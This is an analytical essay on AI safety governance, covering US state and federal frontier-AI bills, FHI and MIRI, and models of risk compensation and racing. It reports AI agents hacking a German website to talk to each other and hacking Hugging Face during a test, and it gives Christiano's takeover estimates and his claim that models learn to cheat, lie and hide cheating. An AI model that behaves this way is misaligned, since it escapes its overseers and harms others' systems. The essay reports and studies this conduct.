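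Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires much less. The advocacy organisations Encode and the Secure AI Project were among its official sponsors, the outside groups that propose a bill and campaign for it. The bill requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It never included the earlier bill's ban on risky releases or its shutdown requirement. An intermediate version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill.

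New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, got a version through the legislature in June 2025 that banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

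Illinois then restored an audit requirement that California had cut. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The advocates therefore got much of the disclosure they wanted, but California and New York refused to ban dangerous releases. Some of the disclosure predated the laws. Barnes's team had helped develop the idea of published safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted one before any state required it. The laws still matter because they stop these companies from quietly abandoning their frameworks.

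An incident at OpenAI illustrates how much the laws leave to the companies. In May 2026, a group of its AI agents hacked into a German website and used it to post messages to each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it quiet. California's reporting rule was already in force but may not have applied. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

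### Bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no law to limit the most capable AI systems. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers' view that the draft's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. If so, the groups behind California's SB 53 influenced a national proposal within a year of that law's passage. Many civil-society groups opposed the draft's proposed three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models.

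Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan later revised without Obernolte's formal support. Two stronger proposals followed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

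| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Approval in advance | Government safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
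| Support from both parties | Not formally | No | Yes, with one Republican |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, since it would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Its main weakness is that, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

The safety community can claim only part of the credit for these bills. Many politicians became interested after OpenAI agents taking a security test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one bill whose sponsors cited the hack as their reason for acting. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind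 and xAI agreed with him. President Trump dismissed their calls and described the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", but his administration set up the Super Intelligence Force a month later.

Voters also put pressure on Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses, but their plans for AI are still unclear. The Hugging Face hack may turn out to be for AI what the Antarctic ozone hole was for CFCs, a shock that made politicians want a rule just when specialists had drafts ready. The community had promoted audits, safety frameworks and incident reports before most members of Congress took an interest.

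Having allies inside a company doesn't guarantee that it will support strict rules. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to legislators leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Forty people and their ideas

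Testing groups and campaigners use arguments and terms developed years earlier, many of them at FHI. The institute never had more than about 40 staff and built no products. Sandberg's figures imply that its main funders gave it about £4.2 million between 2005 and 2016, which is less than the $10 million cost of the single career in the break-even calculation.

Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, found that the chapter on AI kept growing, and turned it into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind. The book became a bestseller in 2014.

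FHI also helped formalise two arguments that people still use to explain why advanced AI could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. FHI also pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts. Later surveys of this kind produced the extinction risk estimates that politicians and journalists now quote.

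The Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme, which Dafoe started in 2017, grew into the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Outside AI, a British prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations.

It is hard to tell what people would have done without these ideas, though it is easy to trace who used them. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and admits that his account isn't unbiased. He adds that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that its associates elsewhere did most of the work to build some fields. Yudkowsky and others were making similar arguments about AI at the time, so the main ideas would probably have appeared without FHI. They might have taken longer to reach universities and governments, which were more willing to listen to Oxford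 philosophers than to a small non-profit in California.

Ideas can also spread in a distorted form. A project connected with FHI produced the claim that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, which Sandberg says is widely cited and widely misunderstood.

The gatekeeper that matters most to a small group may be its own host. The institute did not close for lack of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but a large part went unspent because the faculty couldn't handle the hiring and then, from 2020, froze it. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg partly blames the institute itself, for putting too little effort into university politics.

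The closure probably did less damage than closing a 40-person laboratory with expensive equipment would have. The organisation had already published its ideas, and many of its researchers had moved to other organisations, some of which it had helped to start.

### Faster progress and few limits

Meanwhile, AI has advanced at a speed that worries many people who spent years preparing for it. Infobae reports that Christiano cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably in late 2025 and about 40% a year later. He also thought that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

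On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) gives his words in full. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, but expected the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

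Christiano said he had no quantitative model behind these statements and that any number was a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A law that takes effect after 18 months would not apply during the first half of that three-year period.

His reasons bear directly on the community's best-documented achievement. Companies now train models to get high scores on many kinds of task, and he argues that this teaches the models to want high scores and to cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as following almost the same path as an attempted takeover, though they lacked the ambition to go further and did not treat people as obstacles. He helped invent RLHF, and he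 therefore thinks today's training methods, including the available fixes, can't yet be relied on to keep powerful systems under control.

The community's influence inside companies has limits too. In October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was that they had put safety above the company's near-term interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That is one side of a dispute, but in either case employees cannot overrule their company.

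Binding limits on AI development remain rare. The laws in California and New York allow a developer to build a system of any capability as long as it publishes its plans and reports serious incidents. The federal government has begun to approve models before release, but Hashim and colleagues present this as the administration's practice, which a law like the MONITOR Act would formalize. Without such a law, a president could easily drop the practice.

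### MIRI gives up on a technical solution

In 2024, after more than a decade of work on the mathematics of safe AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time.

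*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states MIRI's aim as "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and believed that nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. It set up a communications team and a team to study how governments could enforce a halt, and continued alignment research on a smaller scale. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

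MIRI, one of the oldest small research groups, concluded that its own kind of work wouldn't succeed in time, which is evidence against the most optimistic view of such groups. It is weaker evidence about other technical research, because MIRI had worked mainly on the theory of ideal reasoning, while most safety researchers now run experiments on existing models. Many of them are more hopeful than MIRI.

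MIRI's new goal is also about as hard as a goal can be, judging by the ozone and climate treaties. Still, the idea has moved closer to ordinary politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The bill hasn't become law, and it would bind only the United States.

### What would count as lower risk?

The AI safety community's impact is the difference between the risk today and what the risk would have been without the community. If the risk is 15% today, the community has done an enormous amount of good if it would otherwise have been 16%, and an enormous amount of harm if it would otherwise have been 14%, even if the risk was only 5% ten years ago. Rising estimates of danger therefore don't show that the community has failed. More people took up safety work partly because AI was becoming more powerful,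 much as a town hires more firefighters when it builds more factories.

Influence on laws and company practices is easier to observe than counterfactual impact, but it lowers the risk only if several other things also go right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new law requires a safety test. There is a 50% chance that the developer of the first truly dangerous system would have skipped the test without the law. The test has a 20% chance of detecting the fault that would cause the catastrophe. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the developer fixes the cause instead of training the model until the test no longer detects anything. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that the law prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, so a 10% risk falls to 9.5%.

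That would be a very good result for one law. But if the test can't detect the fault that matters, the law won't reduce existential risk, however many developers comply. Passing the test could also reassure a company enough to give its model more freedom. If this raised the risk by half a percentage point, it would cancel the whole benefit.

Researchers could study each of these steps. They could hide known faults in models and count how many the auditors find. They could check whether developers' fixes still work in situations the developers didn't know about in advance. Regulators could record how often a failed test delays a release. Good results would be much better evidence of lower risk than the number of laws passed or frameworks published, although they couldn't show how the tests would perform on a system more capable than any that exists.

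## Could a small group make the danger worse?

A group with enough influence to lower a risk may also have enough to raise it. Its expected effect is the chance that it helps times the size of the help, minus the chance that it does harm times the size of the harm. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of lowering existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. Whether it is worth doing still depends on how likely it is to raise the risk, and by how much.

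| Chance of doing harm | Size of the harm, in microdooms | Expected effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Averts 100 microdooms |
| 5% | 1,000 | Averts 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | None |
| 5% | 3,000 | Adds 50 |
| 1% | 20,000 | Adds 100 |

In the last row, the project is ten times as likely to help as to do harm, but it still raises the risk on average because the harm is twenty times as large as the help. Small groups have reason to worry about that case because some of their actions are irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or starting a new race.

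### People who feared AI and helped to build it

People who were afraid of advanced AI helped start three of the companies now building it. DeepMind came first, in 2010. According to LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and secured his backing at an annual AI conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

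OpenAI followed in 2015. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for early work on the dangers of mirror life, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

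Some people in the AI safety community suspect that their largest effect has been to make the danger worse. They spent years telling talented people that AI would be the most important technology in history, and some of those people decided to build it. Others reply that someone would have built it anyway, and that the leading companies would then have been ones that had never thought about the danger.

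The critics are probably right that the three companies brought advanced AI closer, but by years rather than decades, because Google already had its own AI researchers and cheaper computing was making the job easier for everyone.

There is also some evidence that the founders' concerns still matter. The heads of all three companies backed slower development in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Executives who had never worried about AI would have been less likely to back a slowdown. However, expressing support requires little of the three heads, and their companies set the pace of development.

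Each new company also added a competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a race chose unsafe development more often. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't significantly predict their choices once the experimenters accounted for the state of the race. A game is weak evidence about companies, but this one suggests that a careful company that takes the lead could make its rivals less careful.

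An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless company builds the first truly dangerous system and 15% if a careful one does. Suppose also that founding a careful company speeds up the race, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If the new company has probability p of building that system first, the risk becomes (22 − 5p)%, so founding it lowers the risk only if p is above 40%. If speeding up the race adds only half a point, p has to be above just 10%.

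### Chalk for a climber who is bound to fall

Safety work that succeeds might also raise the risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she will break only a few bones.

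Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

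If all four claims are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Learning from human feedback fits the pattern fairly well, since it made chatbots good enough to sell and the sales helped pay for more powerful ones.

One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They also think that near-perfect safety takes ever-increasing precision, while doing damage takes none. They think using powerful AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because danger would sometimes get ahead by chance even if the two were evenly matched on average.

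A second reply is to accept that failures will happen and to limit the damage. One answer is that limiting damage is usually harder than preventing failures.

The third reply is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate why with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. You can save only the village. Doing so makes the first attack larger, because it now hits the town, but you should obviously still save the village. They think AI is different because later disasters aren't certain and an early one might make people more careful.

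The argument for letting a small disaster happen depends on it preventing a larger one. That might happen, but a company whose model fails usually fixes the fault and continues from the same level of capability, unlike a climber who breaks an ankle and goes home. Accidents can change minds, but they don't have to kill 10,000 people to do so, as the Hugging Face hack's effect on Congress shows.

Whether failure is certain matters just as much. Suppose the first failure would kill a million people without a safety measure and 1.2 million with it. If the measure has more than a one in six chance of preventing failure, it saves lives on average. If the measure instead delayed failure until it would kill all eight billion people, it would need more than a 99.98% chance of preventing failure to save lives on average. This assumes that the smaller disaster would have prevented the larger one. Svarc,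 replying to a related paper by Cappelen and others, objects that they haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. A reader of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main measure people are arguing for is a pause, which would keep the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their conclusion might support bans on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. They also exempt handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt, could accept most of this. The argument is strongest against techniques that make a system reliable enough to sell without making it safe at higher capability.

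### When developers spend safety on speed

People often respond to protection by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat belt laws, and that this cancelled part of the laws' benefit. It also cites later research that found rougher play in youth ice hockey after helmets became compulsory.

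Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies AI governance, modeled this effect in AI with four co-authors, including Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. Developers choose how capable a system to build, and a more capable system is more likely both to beat its rivals and to cause a disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of capability safer, so developers can build something more capable at the same risk.

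Suppose a breakthrough halves the chance of disaster at each level of capability, from 10% to 5% at the level developers now choose. If they respond by building systems that are 1.5 times as risky, the chance of disaster rises to 7.5%, and half the benefit is gone. If they build systems that are twice as risky, the chance returns to 10%. Drivers rarely take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement, but developers in a close race might, because each falls behind if it holds back while the others don't.

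In the model, risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions this requires "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety research is sure to reduce risk if developers are already building the most capable systems they can, because they have no room to take more risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when companies are careless. When companies are fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing until safety becomes so cheap that developers reach the limit of what they can build. The model doesn't account for safety research raising this limit too.

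Helping only the careful developers is a less dependable alternative than it sounds. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager also co-wrote, examines subsidies for computing power and concludes that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably promote safety when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady speed. Once the leading system is more advanced than people know how to make safe, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms race if this danger is low and hold back if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

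In the simplest version, the yearly chance of disaster is a constant h whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Two evenly matched firms then both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

h > (1 − g) × k,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and k is how fast their profits grow when both race. Suppose k is 10% a year. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, holding back pays only if h is above 5%. If safety advances at 80% of their top speed, holding back pays if h is above 2%. With a danger of 3% a year, faster safety research would therefore make holding back the better choice.

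But suppose someone then finds a patch that cuts the danger of going beyond safe limits from 3% a year to 1%. Firms now do better by racing than by holding back. If they race, the patch has raised the yearly chance of disaster from zero to 1%. In this model, research encourages restraint when it lets people build more capable systems safely, but can encourage a race when it only makes exceeding those limits less deadly.

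Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing, because each firm may still expect the other to race. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its best systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both problems are reasons to help companies check on each other as well as to study safety.

Safety research can also have uneven effects because companies choose whether to use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that cautious companies lose time by adopting new tests, while reckless ones ignore the tests and move ahead. This is plausible for expensive tests that no law requires. It is less plausible for safeguards that customers want, because reckless companies have their own reasons to adopt them.

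A law can backfire if it covers the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developers of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak rules for the specialists alone can reduce safety, perhaps because the developers leave more of the safety work to them, while suitable standards for both groups lead to better results than no regulation. The laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this particular mistake because they apply to developers.

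### Ten groups and one mistake

Suppose ten well-meaning groups could each do something harmful, such as publishing a method that helps people make weapons, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone can act alone, the decision belongs to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the act, much as the highest bidder in an auction is often someone who has overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and overran huge areas of farmland.

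Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible. He kept the idea to himself until war broke out, then told colleagues. They say this triggered Britain's bomb project, but the Frisch–Peierls memorandum did more to start it. The case is still a good illustration, because several physicists could each have started the project.

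The curse may also apply to AI companies. Many people have probably considered starting a company to build AI more safely than everyone else. Those who went ahead were probably the most optimistic about what their company would achieve. This is a reason to trust their estimates less, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The 65% figure would be lower for groups that think alike. If all ten always make the same mistakes, the chance that any of them acts is 10%. For people who have read the same books and work in the same few offices, the chance is between 10% and 65%, but they are also less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

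Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Kevin Esvelt and David Relman did this with their worries about mirror life. Sharing doesn't work when people still disagree afterwards, or when the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Another remedy is for each group to assume that it is the most optimistic of all those who could act, and ask whether the act would still look good. In one example, harmful and beneficial acts are equally common, and people's errors are typically as large as the real differences between acts. On a scale where a typical error is 1, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could each act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it is 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, but anyone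 can demand stronger evidence when many others could have acted and haven't.

The groups can also agree on who decides. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would reduce the 65% chance to 10%. A vote requiring six of the ten groups to agree would reduce it to about 1 in 6,800. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought" and give the pause before Asilomar as an example.

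Requiring groups to agree before any of them acts can prevent harmful acts, but it can also prevent good ones. Suppose an act would be beneficial, but each of ten groups has only a 40% chance of recognising this. The chance that the act goes ahead is over 99% if any group may act alone, but 17% if six must agree.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their argument, because people acting alone brought about much of what we now consider progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform.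 Bostrom and colleagues argue, however, that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the pressure to conform may now be weaker in science because scientists win prizes for being first.

Both sides could be right about different decisions. Deferring to others makes most sense when an act is irreversible and the most harm it could do is much greater than the most good. Publishing instructions for a mirror bacterium would be such an act, but publishing an unpopular argument about AI policy usually wouldn't.

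The same problem arises when a good plan needs everyone's consent, because a single group that wrongly refuses can block it.

### When nobody can tell which effects will be larger

All these sums depend on estimated probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate them for the distant future. Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote *The case for strong longtermism*, distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. Helping someone across a road may change whom they meet, and so who is born centuries later, but you can ignore those changes because you have no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

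AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also speed up a race or encourage developers to take more risk. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) raises the more disturbing possibility that safety work that prevents extinction could increase some s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI system that wiped out humanity and cared nothing for conscious life might leave a universe with little suffering in it, while a system that partly shared human values might create vast numbers of beings who suffer.

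He quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who found AI-related projects "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive" whenever he examined them. Muehlhauser ended up funding almost entirely indirect work, such as producing knowledge and training people.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who acknowledged his personal interest in the question, replied that uncertainty is no reason to give up. If two teams have an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game, and one studies the rules while the other watches television, the first is more likely to win, even though its plans may turn out to be bad. Firefighters also put out house fires even though wetting the walls might have unexpected effects. Byrnes thinks Muehlhauser's comment was mainly about governance, where he expects projects to backfire more often than in technical research.

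His examples are persuasive when the direct effect is clear and the possible harm is vague, but less so when both are specific, as with founding an AI company. Suppose a project would avert 1,000 microdooms if it helped and add 1,000 if it did harm. If the chances of helping and of doing harm could each be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the expected effect could be anything from averting 100 microdooms to adding 100. If the chance of helping is unchanged but the chance of harm is at most 2%, the project averts at least 30 in expectation, and we can recommend it without knowing the exact probabilities.

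Nobody can escape cluelessness by avoiding AI work, because saving a child from malaria also affects who lives centuries from now, and so does doing nothing. If the distant future counts, the long-run effects of malaria nets are just as hard to foresee as those of AI work. But for people who count only those now alive, cluelessness weakens the case for nets less, because their direct effect has been tested.

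Some work on existential risk looks fairly unlikely to make the danger worse because it gives little help to anyone building something dangerous. Byrnes's example is working out what would happen if a programmer accidentally reversed a plus or minus sign in an AI system's goal. Finding asteroids is also safer than developing ways to deflect them, which someone could misuse. Outside inspection of companies' unreleased AI systems looks promising too, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can hold back more easily when they can't hide their progress. Inspection would be less useful if companies could choose friendly inspectors or use a good result to justify taking more risk.

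Training people is riskier than it looks. The skills for making an AI system safe overlap heavily with the skills for making it more capable, and the companies that build these systems can pay much more than most non-profits. If a programme trains 100 people and ten of them go on to speed up AI development, it raises the risk on average if each of those ten does more than nine times as much harm as each of the other 90 does good.
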